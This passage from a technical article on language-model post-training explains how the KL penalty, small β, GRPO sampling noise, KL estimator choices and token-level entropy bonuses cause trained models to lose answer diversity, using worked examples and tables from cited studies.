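where M(c) is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's wordings of that answer. If M is the same for every class, the reference model's answer-level spread survives untouched, even if training changes the style of the text completely. This is the best case for the KL penalty. A reward for politeness, say, would leave the model's factual uncertainty alone as long as every answer had an equal supply of polite wordings.

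The condition is fragile because M averages exponentials of reward. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two positions. Every wording of the first has reward 0. For the second, 99% of wordings have reward 0, and the 1% that are unusually well put have reward 1. The positions differ by only 0.01 in average reward. But at β = 0.1, M is 1 for the first and 221 for the second, so the target gives the second position 99.5% of its probability. When β is small, a position's share depends far more on its best-scoring wordings than on its average reward.

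### How a majority becomes unanimity

Where do reward gaps come from when people disagree? Let p be the share of raters who prefer a to b, and suppose the reward model fits them perfectly. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

p / (1 − p) = exp( r(a) − r(b) )

Substituting this into the odds gives a power law:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues write the same result as π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) p^(1/β). For β between 0.01 and 0.1, the target raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer answer a, the odds at β = 0.1 are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the model gives answer a 99.9999% of the time.

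Slocum and colleagues also apply this to choices that hardly matter. They argue that the ideal model would nearly always use the same one of two synonyms, even though raters barely care which. Whether it would depends on β. A 51–49 preference becomes about 60–40 at β = 0.1, which still leaves a good mix, and 98–2 at β = 0.01. Moderate preferences become lopsided even at β = 0.1. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. If the odds between methods follow the power law, then at β = 0.1 the model tries coordinates in only 1.7% of attempts, which hurts it on problems that need them.

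Some measured gaps are on this scale. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even choice among several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between options exceeded 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. At β = 0.1 and starting from even odds, the formula gives such a gap only if raters prefer one option 80% of the time. Raters are unlikely to prefer one outcome of a fair draw that strongly, so the ideal solution probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

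The power law extends to more than two answers if a single reward for each answer can account for all of the raters' choices. No such rewards exist when preferences are circular, as when most people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. When they do exist, the reward for each answer can be the logarithm of the share of people who rank it first. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, with four answers splitting 55/20/15/10. The table shows the target distribution for that survey when the reference model assigns all four answers equal probability.

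| Answer | People | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 55% | 55% | 81% | 99.996% |
| Expand education and job training | 20% | 20% | 11% | 0.004% |
| Introduce a universal basic income | 15% | 15% | 6% | 0.0002% |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.000004% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the survey's shares, and at β = 0.5 it squares each share before rescaling. At β = 0.1, the top of the usual range, the model chooses something other than the minimum wage in only about one answer in 23,000, although 45% of people would.

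The column for β = 1 matches the survey only because the reference model gives every answer equal probability. If pretraining had already produced the 55/20/15/10 split, the target at β = 1 would square each share and rescale, giving 81/11/6/3. No finite β would return the original split, because the reward would still have some effect.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) mainly criticize this dependence on the reference model in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Their result holds even for an oracle reward model, one that represents human preferences perfectly. The distortion comes from the objective, so better reward modelling would not help, although earlier work had often blamed narrow output on poor reward models.

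At β = 1, preference collapse requires a lopsided reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer a 99 times for every time it gives answer b, while 70% of people prefer b. The target still gives answer a 97.7% of the time, because the KL penalty favours the answer the reference model already gives more often, even though the reward favours the majority's choice. A small β can also cause collapse, as Xiao and colleagues discuss in an appendix. At β = 0.1, the target gives an answer that 70% of people prefer more than 99% of the time, even if the reference model is neutral.

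To check whether reference models are lopsided, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. For most pairs, one response had nearly all of the combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. But these are probabilities of complete strings, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is responsible, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A long response can be far less probable than a short one that takes the same position. The position may still be common, because there are so many long ways to state it. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the reference model is lopsided between views as well as between texts.

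Matching the raters is not always desirable either. Xiao and colleagues call for it only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. Both teams propose fixing the target by treating entropy separately from closeness to the reference model.

### What it costs to drop a view

The KL penalty is supposed to resist all this, so it is worth calculating how much resistance it offers. KL divergence obeys a chain rule like the one for entropy:

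KL(text) = KL(class) + average KL(text given class)

The KL divergence averages the log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's over the trained model's own answers. Suppose training removes some answers entirely, and the answers it keeps had a total probability of s in the reference model. The divergence is smallest when the probability of every remaining answer is scaled up by the same factor, 1/s. The log-ratio is then −ln s for each of these answers, so the average is also −ln s. This minimum depends only on s, regardless of how many answers the model has lost or how different they were.

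| Share of the reference model kept | KL cost in nats | Cost in reward at β = 0.1 | Cost in reward at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.051 | 0.0051 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.46 | 0.046 |

Removing a view that the reference model expresses 40% of the time costs 0.51 nats, or 0.05 of reward at β = 0.1.

If the 40% view's reward is lower than the other view's by g, dropping it raises the average reward by 0.4g. This gain exceeds the KL penalty for dropping the view once g is above 0.13, which corresponds to raters preferring the other view 53% of the time. Just above that threshold, the model would score better by never expressing the 40% view than by staying as it was, but the best solution is to express it 16% of the time. If raters prefer the other view 73% of the time, the best solution is to express the 40% view only 0.003%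 of the time.

The penalty is much larger for adding answers than for dropping them. It is infinite if the trained model can produce a text that the reference model never would. Raising a view from 1% of answers to 100% incurs nine times the penalty of dropping a view that appears in 40% of them.

As with entropy, wording accounts for most of the KL divergence. If training changes the tone of a 200-token reply and this adds an average of 0.05 nats per token, the change in tone adds 10 nats in total, about twenty times as much as losing the 40% view adds.

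### Raters who like typical text

So far the reward has reflected what people prefer between the answers themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also like text for being typical. They point to psychological findings that people find familiar and easily processed statements more truthful and more appealing. To model this, they write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + λ ln π_ref(y)

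where r_true is the real quality of the answer and λ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the target distribution turns π_ref(y) × exp( λ ln π_ref(y) / β ) into a single power of π_ref:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + λ/β) × exp( r_true(y) / β )

An exponent above one sharpens the reference distribution, as sampling at a low temperature would, so even equally good answers no longer keep their relative probabilities. If λ is 0.57, one of the paper's estimates, and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Three equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would then end up at about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. An entropy bonus lowers the exponent, and if its weight α equaled λ, it would cancel the effect of λ.

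Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token under a large base model. The estimate of λ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

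They also tested four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 52 to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. One of these datasets has labels from GPT-4 and another is a hybrid, so the pattern is not purely due to human psychology.

The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size is much less certain, because equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clear, fluent response is likely to be both better and more probable under a base model, so some of what the regression attributes to typicality may be a reasonable preference for good writing.

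A more serious problem is that the test measured log-probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for responses of a fixed length L is 1 + λ/(βL). At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.57, the exponent is 2.1 for a 5-token answer but 1.03 for a 200-token one. So the bias could strongly sharpen a choice among short answers, such as names or numbers, but barely affect a choice among essays unless β is much smaller.

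If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons won't remove it, because a larger dataset only estimates the raters' taste more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and adds that collapse is not inevitable, since outputs can also be more varied than the distribution they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### When disagreement is a mistake

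Slocum and colleagues raise a good argument for sharpening, though it counts against their own proposal. Raters disagree partly because they make mistakes. In the preference data for Slocum and colleagues' chat experiments, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of this is thought to be random error. Exaggerating the majority preference then reduces this noise, as taking a vote would.

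Suppose a factual question has two candidate answers, and each rater independently picks the right one 63% of the time. With enough raters, the split settles at 63–37, leaving almost no doubt about which answer is right. A model that matched the raters would still give the wrong answer 37% of the time. At β = 0.1, with a neutral reference model, the target gives the right answer 99.5% of the time. The smaller β is plainly better here, and a model that reproduces the raters' distribution is badly calibrated.

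Experiments by Slocum and colleagues are consistent with this. Their models performed best at settings between standard training and full proportionality to the raters, and the researchers suggest that noise in the data is one reason. Xiao and colleagues defend β on different grounds. They argue that reward models are imperfect, so r/β may be closer to people's true preferences than r is, in which case β corrects the reward's scale. That is possible, but they also say that reward models typically overfit their training comparisons. Overfitting tends to make reward gaps too large, and correcting that would require a β above 1, not one of 0.1 or 0.01.

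The argument from noise fails when the 37% are not mistaken. If the question is whether a city should spend money on parks or buses, a 63–37 split may accurately reflect what people want, and turning it into 99.5–0.5 misrepresents them. The reward model learns the same gap whether or not the minority is mistaken, and training divides it by the same β.

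## Why trained models end up narrower than the ideal solution

In one experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, the ideal solution is easy to work out, but training did not reach it. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write the number in a fixed format. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Since both numbers earn the same reward, the ideal solution keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model does, whatever the value of β. Across a range of β values and several random seeds, most runs learned the format almost perfectly. All but one ended up giving only 1s or only 2s.

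Most of the collapsed runs gave only 1s, which the model already favoured before training. An overwhelming initial preference would explain those runs, but not the other collapsed runs, which gave only 2s, because no target with equal rewards reverses the reference model's preference. Runs with the same prompt and reward finished on different numbers, so chance must have played a part. The model could also mix its answers, since many runs with a modified reward gave 1s and 2s almost equally often.

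### Sampling noise

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the dominant algorithm for training on verifiable rewards. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and gives each one an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. Suppose a group of eight contains five 1s and two 2s, all valid, and one badly formatted answer. The seven valid answers have the same advantage, but training raises the probability of 1 five times and of 2 only twice. Even if this imbalance was due to chance, the next group is sampled from a model that is now more likely to answer 1 than 2.

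In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) isolated this effect in a simulation with 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 responses represented two correct ways of solving a problem, and each set started with about 48% of the probability. Responses in either set earned a reward of 1, and the other 260 earned 0. The two sets would have stayed equally likely with infinitely large groups, but their probabilities drifted apart with groups of 8, 16 or 32. Smaller groups generally made the drift worse.

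Li and colleagues then checked whether an under-sampled set, meaning one with fewer than one response per group on average, could recover. Of 900 runs, some of which started with sets of unequal size, 832 had an under-sampled set within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those recovered in the next 200 steps, and in the typical run the under-sampled set's probability fell rapidly towards zero.

A short calculation shows why recovery is so rare. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities in the usual way, with a softmax. In plain policy-gradient training, the average change in the score of answer y is proportional to

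π(y) × ( f(y) − E[f] ), where f(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The factor π(y) is there because the algorithm learns only from answers it samples. It makes the reward raise the score of the more likely of two correct answers faster, so a lead tends to grow even without noise. It also weakens the KL penalty when an answer has become rare, which is when the penalty is most needed. If the reference model splits evenly between two correct answers, the penalty's pull back toward 50% is about 30 times weaker on an answer that has fallen to 0.1% than on one that has fallen to 25%.

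This kind of drift isn't inevitable. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, with 100 possible answers and 32 samples per step, equally rewarded answers kept their relative probabilities. But Li and colleagues also found signs of drift in real models. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and counted a correct solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. Forgetting was severe after ordinary GRPO, but fell to between 0 and 4% when they stored correct solutions from the original model and trained on those that had become less likely. This result fits their explanation because replay reaches solutions that the model no longer samples, but training on old solutions would probably reduce forgetting whatever the cause.

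### How noise accumulates

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, that noise in training lowers entropy on average. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, and each training step shifts 10 percentage points from one to the other in a random direction. After one step, the split is 60–40 or 40–60. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.97 either way. After two steps, it averages 0.94 bits. Some steps restore the balance, but average entropy keeps falling.

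Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for *iterative self-distillation*, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples. This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every answer, so the reward favors no answer over another. The parameters follow a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its current value. If entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each possible step, as it is in the two-answer example, these random steps lower entropy on average.

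The proof implies that expected entropy should still fall if every answer earns −1 instead, because the noise still averages to zero. This is surprising, since training then pushes down the likeliest answers most often, which ought to spread the probability out. The fall should come from rare but large drops in entropy, and Huang and colleagues observed this pattern when they ran the experiment.

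A pure random walk of this kind eventually stops at one answer, and the chance of stopping at a given answer equals its initial probability. If a model starts with 70% 1s, about 70% of runs should end with only 1s and the rest with only 2s. The 1-or-2 experiment showed the same general pattern, although the reward probably also increased the lead of whichever answer got ahead early.

Noise does lasting damage when the training target changes with the model. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, the ideal step moves a model towards its own current distribution over correct answers. If the model has stopped producing 2s by chance, its target has no 2s either, and the objective does not penalize their absence. A KL penalty keeps a frozen reference model in the objective, so the target still depends on the original ratio of answers.

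Algorithms such as GRPO subtract an average reward partly to reduce the noise in their gradient estimates. In tests by Huang and colleagues, such noise-reducing methods slowed the fall in entropy, and the models eventually reached similar rewards on the training problems.

A fall in total entropy isn't always a loss of variety among good answers, though. For a model that is right with probability ρ, the chain rule for entropy gives

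H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(correct answers) + (1 − ρ) H(wrong answers)

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 1 bit. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the figures are 200 and 50 nats. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then cuts the total from about 155 nats to 80, even if the correct answers remain exactly as varied as before.

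### Targets that a model can't represent

The model may sometimes be unable to match the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this problem for rewards of 1 and 0. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the *filtered model*, the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. To sample from it one token at a time, a model has to weight each token by the chance that the reference model would go on to finish correctly. On a hard problem, that can mean knowing which openings lead to a right answer before working it out. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier, since it takes only one fixed token at each position. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no ordinary language model can match the filtered model.

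When a model cannot reach the target, training must trade accuracy against KL divergence, and a small β gives accuracy most of the weight. At β = 0.01, one extra percentage point of correct answers offsets one nat of KL divergence. Dymetman compares two candidate models on a problem with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of samples. In this example, the narrower candidate scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

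Dymetman also trained a tiny model on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepted the nine sequences whose first and last tokens matched. The model chose its third token based only on the second, without access to the first, so its safest strategy was to write the same token three times. The table shows how its range of outputs narrowed as β fell.

| β | Share of the commonest sequence, 000 | Entropy in nats |
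|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.06 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single token. The trained model gives almost no probability to any of the six. Dymetman shows that the same restricted model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution, but the version that best fitted that distribution by forward KL was correct only 39% of the time.

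Since Dymetman computed every gradient exactly, sampling noise can't explain this collapse. Removing the memory restriction, so that the model could represent the filtered distribution, didn't prevent collapse at small β either. The reward was so steep at the start that it drove the model towards a single answer before the model could get near the target. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem. A developer might therefore preserve more variety by lowering β gradually than by starting with a small β.

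Misspecification, meaning that the model cannot represent the target distribution, is an unlikely cause of the 1-or-2 result, because Qwen2.5-3B could produce a mix of the two numbers. Misspecification is more plausible for long mathematical arguments, but little research has examined how far large language models fall short of their filtered distributions.

### Estimating the KL penalty

So far the argument has assumed that the code applies the KL penalty in the objective. It often applies something else. An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible answer, so training software estimates it from the tokens the model samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the two most common formulas. If ρₜ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained model's, they are

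K1 = − log ρₜ

K3 = ρₜ − 1 − log ρₜ

The K1 and K3 estimators both average to the true KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. K1 is 0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the second, while K3 is 0.10 and 0.58. Weighted by the trained model's probabilities, both average 0.19 nats. K3 is never negative and varies less, so developers often prefer it.

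Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and a correct estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model's parameters changes both the value of the estimate's formula for a given token and which tokens the model samples. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss, the software differentiates the formula but ignores the change in sampling. If the developer subtracts it from the reward instead, training accounts for the change in sampling but treats the formula's value as fixed.

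For K1, all of the true gradient comes from the change in sampling. Its direct part averages to zero, because

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but, on average, no penalty. Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
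|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct for the reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Matches a token-by-token forward KL | Stable |

GRPO popularized putting the K3 estimator in the loss, so many models supposedly trained with a reverse KL penalty were trained with a different one. Shah and colleagues found that models were more accurate with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. They measured accuracy rather than variety, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two preserves more answers.

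In principle, a forward KL should resist dropping answers more strongly than a reverse KL, but training can correct a rare token's probability only when the model samples that token. If the reference model gives a token 50% and the trained model gives it 0.1%, K3 in the loss multiplies the correction by 500, but the correction comes only about once in a thousand samples. Most groups don't include the token at all. GX-Chen and colleagues report that neither direction of KL preserves variety without further changes.

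### Learning that spreads between prompts

Training on one prompt can also narrow a model's answers to another, an effect Tomihari (2026) studied in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. Before choosing a token, a language model turns the text so far into a vector, and a final layer converts that vector into a score for every token. If the vectors for two texts point in similar directions, rewarding a token after one text also raises its score after the other. The average cosine similarity between vectors from unrelated samples, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

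Tomihari proves that if no two vectors point in opposing directions, one part of each rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, in every context. Because the model usually samples tokens that are already likely, this part strengthens its existing preferences. The proof doesn't cover the other part of the update, which depends on how the vectors change and can distinguish between contexts. It also doesn't show that every step narrows the model, because updates on answers with a negative advantage push the tokens in those answers down.

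In the accompanying experiment, Tomihari fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on example answers and then trained it with GRPO on general requests, using a reward model's scores. The first token's entropy fell with each epoch. When the prompt asked for a description of two children playing with a ball on a beach, probability became more concentrated on some opening words. The first token is convenient to measure because its distribution depends only on the prompt, but it often reflects only how an answer begins.

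Tomihari therefore also sampled several complete answers to each prompt and used vector representations of their meaning and style to measure how much they differed. Both semantic and stylistic diversity fell during training, so the change went beyond opening words. But a reward model gives different answers different scores, so the ideal solution may also be narrower than the model was before training. The experiment shows that variety fell, but not how much of the fall came from failing to reach that solution.

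Some of the improvement in reward seems to have come from this concentration. When Tomihari let each model make several attempts and kept the best, the gap between the fine-tuned model and the same model after GRPO training shrank as the number of attempts grew. The fine-tuned model could already produce many of the high-scoring answers but did so less often.

### Recipes without a KL term

Many developers have stopped using the KL penalty. Lambert's examples from 2026 include GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and Dymetman cites two papers from 2025, *DAPO* and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, that advocate dropping it. The reason given is that the penalty is needlessly conservative for models that learn to reason at length. The experiments by Shah and colleagues give this some support, since a smaller β led to higher accuracy in both stable configurations.

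The penalty can still help keep training stable. Large training runs often save time by learning from answers that an older copy of the model wrote. When Shah and colleagues trained on answers written 5 to 20 updates earlier, runs without a KL term became unstable, while runs with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stayed stable. They add that regularly resetting the reference model to a recent version of the trained model can close the performance gap between training with the penalty and training without it. But resets weaken the penalty's protection of variety, because any answer lost before a reset is also missing from the new reference model.

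Without a KL term, a model can lose variety and still score better on familiar problems. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 20 epochs on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and measured how many test problems it solved at least once in k attempts (*pass@k*). Versions trained without the KL term did better on problems similar to the training set, but their scores collapsed on Apex2025, a much harder set.

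### What a stronger penalty can cure

A larger β counteracts random drift as long as the neglected answers still appear among the samples. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a strong KL penalty preserved the entropy of correct answers but severely limited the gain in accuracy. The penalty is much better at preventing the loss of answers than at restoring them, because its effect weakens as an answer's probability falls. Li and colleagues tested recovery only at β = 0.01 and 0.05, so a much larger value might restore more answers, though GX-Chen and colleagues saw collapse at every β they tested. Larger groups reduce the noise directly and leave the target unchanged, but generating the extra answers takes a lot of compute.

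A larger β also reduces misspecification, but it leads to more wrong answers. It moves the target back towards the reference model, which the trained model can represent because it started there. In Dymetman's three-token example, the reference model is right about 35% of the time, so even a perfect solution at β = 0.5 would be right only 80% of the time.

Fixing a faulty KL estimator requires changing the code, because raising β can't repair it. With K1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so a larger β adds noise but no pull towards the reference model. With K3 in the reward, Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

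Narrowing is harder to prevent when training on some prompts also changes the model's answers to others. A stronger penalty reduces how far the model moves on the training prompts, and so probably reduces the side effects elsewhere. But it measures drift only on those prompts, so the model can still become narrower on questions outside the training set.

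## What a token-level entropy bonus does

Some developers who drop the KL penalty add an entropy bonus instead, to keep the model from settling too early on a few responses. Training software usually computes this bonus from the randomness of each next token, not from the spread of whole responses.

### Next tokens and whole responses

At position j of a sampled response, the model gives a probability to every token v in its vocabulary, so software can compute the entropy of that choice exactly:

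Hⱼ = − Σ π(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) log π(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, write the standard bonus as the average over the n tokens of a response, multiplied by a coefficient α:

α × ( H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ ) / n

The bonus is cheap because the model has to calculate these probabilities anyway, whereas measuring answer-level spread takes many sampled responses.

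By the chain rule, the entropy of a whole response still equals the expected sum of its token entropies. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that appending a token to a text involves no chance, so all the randomness in a response comes from the choice of tokens. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) relies on the chain-rule equality to justify using average token entropy as a practical proxy for a model's uncertainty.

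However, the equality does not hold for the gradients used in training. *SCOPE-RL* splits the gradient of response entropy into two parts. One changes the distribution at the current position, and the other changes which texts the model is likely to reach later. The usual bonus includes only the first part, because the software treats the sampled text as fixed. It therefore does not reward an opening sentence for leaving ten proofs available instead of one, which is the shortcoming Levine noted.

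### How wording can absorb the whole bonus

Even the full gradient would reward total entropy, which is the spread across answers plus the average spread of wordings within an answer. Suppose a model replies to a yes-or-no question in 50 tokens. The first is "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and the rest are nearly certain. The choice of answer contributes 0.69 nats. Now suppose the model always says "Yes" but uses a synonym once in 500 times at each of the other 49 positions. Each position then contributes 0.014 nats, for a total of 0.71. The bonus is slightly higher, although the model never answers "No".

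The reward makes the model likely to keep randomness in wording while losing it across answers. Synonyms usually earn the same reward, so varying the wording doesn't lower the reward, but different answers often earn different rewards. At a typical coefficient of 0.001, even a bonus on the full sum of token entropies would make an even split between two answers worth only 0.0007 of reward. A reward gap of 0.01 would easily outweigh that.

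### When entropy explodes

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without a KL term, using Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. Training stayed stable with α = 0.001, but the bonus did little to control entropy, and the model converged early, much as it did without the bonus. With α = 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40.

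They then compared how the original and the exploded model answered a competition question. The original put nearly all of its first-token probability on a few sensible tokens. The exploded model's first-token distribution was nearly uniform, with many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. The rest of its answer was largely meaningless, with high entropy at almost every position.

The size of the vocabulary explains much of this. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens puts all its probability on one next token. Moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative raises the entropy at that position from 0 to 0.056 nats. Scattering the same 1% evenly over the vocabulary raises it to 0.175 nats, about three times as much. If the model scattered 1% this way at every position, fewer than 1% of its 500-token responses would contain no random tokens. Jiang and colleagues also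 suspect a chain reaction, in which one odd token makes the model's predictions of later tokens less certain.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion by proving a bound on how far training can fall short of the best possible reward. A bonus improves one part of the bound, because training then tolerates noisy gradients better. But it also adds a bias of up to

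α × ( ln(number of possible responses) − ln(number of best responses) )

With α = 0.001, a vocabulary of 100,000 and responses of 1,000 tokens, the first logarithm is about 11,500. The bias could then be as large as 11, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, unless an enormous number of responses are equally good. This is a worst case, and runs at 0.001 do not usually end in gibberish, but it shows why a method that works in games and robotics might not work for language models. Shen notes that games and robotics tasks typically have action spaces and episode lengths in the hundreds. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

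### Restricting the bonus to sensible tokens

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, SIREN (selective entropy regularization), changes the bonus in three ways. A *top-p mask* keeps only the most likely tokens at each position, just enough of them to reach a total probability of p, and SIREN computes entropy within that set. A *peak-entropy mask* keeps only the positions in each response where this entropy is highest. Finally, SIREN replaces the bonus with a penalty on distance from an anchor:

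α × ( H̄ − H₀ )²

where H̄ is the average entropy over the selected positions and H₀ is its value at the start of training. The penalty therefore pushes entropy down when it rises above the starting level.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. For the majority vote, the model answers each question 8 or 32 times, and its most common answer is graded as its final answer.

| Training | Majority vote, % correct | Single responses, % correct |
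|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Plain bonus, α = 0.001 | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without the top-p mask | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without the peak-entropy mask | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| SIREN without the anchor | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Anchor alone | 52.3 | 43.6 |

The plain bonus made almost no difference. The anchor seems to matter most, since without it entropy rose too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001. SIREN's 5.4-point lead over the plain bonus in the majority vote is less certain than it looks, because more than half of it comes from five problems. Two of the five benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and SIREN solved five more of those 60 problems than the plain bonus did. SIREN also came first on two other models, by 2.4 and 2.8 points.

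A majority vote doesn't measure variety, because a model that always gave the right answer would get a perfect score. Jiang and colleagues cite perplexity as evidence of variety, measuring how poorly the original model predicts the trained models' responses. Perplexity was higher for SIREN's responses than for the other trained models' responses, but unusual wording raises it as much as unusual reasoning does. Pass@k is better evidence that SIREN kept more ways to reach a solution. SIREN's pass@k was strong on most of the benchmarks, though slightly worse than some alternatives on AIME 2024.

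Shen's similar method, AEnt, uses a *clamped entropy*, which leaves out the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It adjusts the coefficient to keep this entropy within a chosen range. In two experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the plain bonus improved average accuracy across six benchmarks by 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points, and AEnt improved it by 1.8 and 2.7. With a constant coefficient, clamped entropy rose uncontrollably midway through training. The model then repeated patterns of reasoning, which made its responses longer but no more accurate.

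### What the extra entropy consists of

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy bonus coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative coefficient, which rewards certainty, made entropy collapse faster than it did with no bonus. A coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse, and at 0.002 entropy kept climbing late in training. Jiang and colleagues saw little effect at 0.001 on the same model with different training data, so the suitable coefficient may vary between runs.

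During training, Jin and colleagues also measured the *n-gram diversity* of responses to competition problems. This is the share of distinct tokens among all the tokens in the responses, multiplied by the same share for sequences of two, three, four and five tokens. It rose and fell with entropy, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.88 over the four settings (1 means that two quantities always rank the same way). Results were similar for Self-BLEU, which measures how much each response overlaps with the others.

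Both measure wording. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 15" give different answers but score only 0.42 on words and pairs, because five of their eight words and four of their six word pairs are distinct. "The answer is 12" and "We get 12 here" give the same answer but score 0.88. Token entropy's correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that it tracks the variety of phrases, but is little evidence that it tracks the variety of answers or methods. *DyJR* (2026) also objects that token entropy cannot distinguish a different way of reasoning from a different choice of words. In its test, average accuracy was 29.7% with a plain entropy bonus and 29.8% without it.

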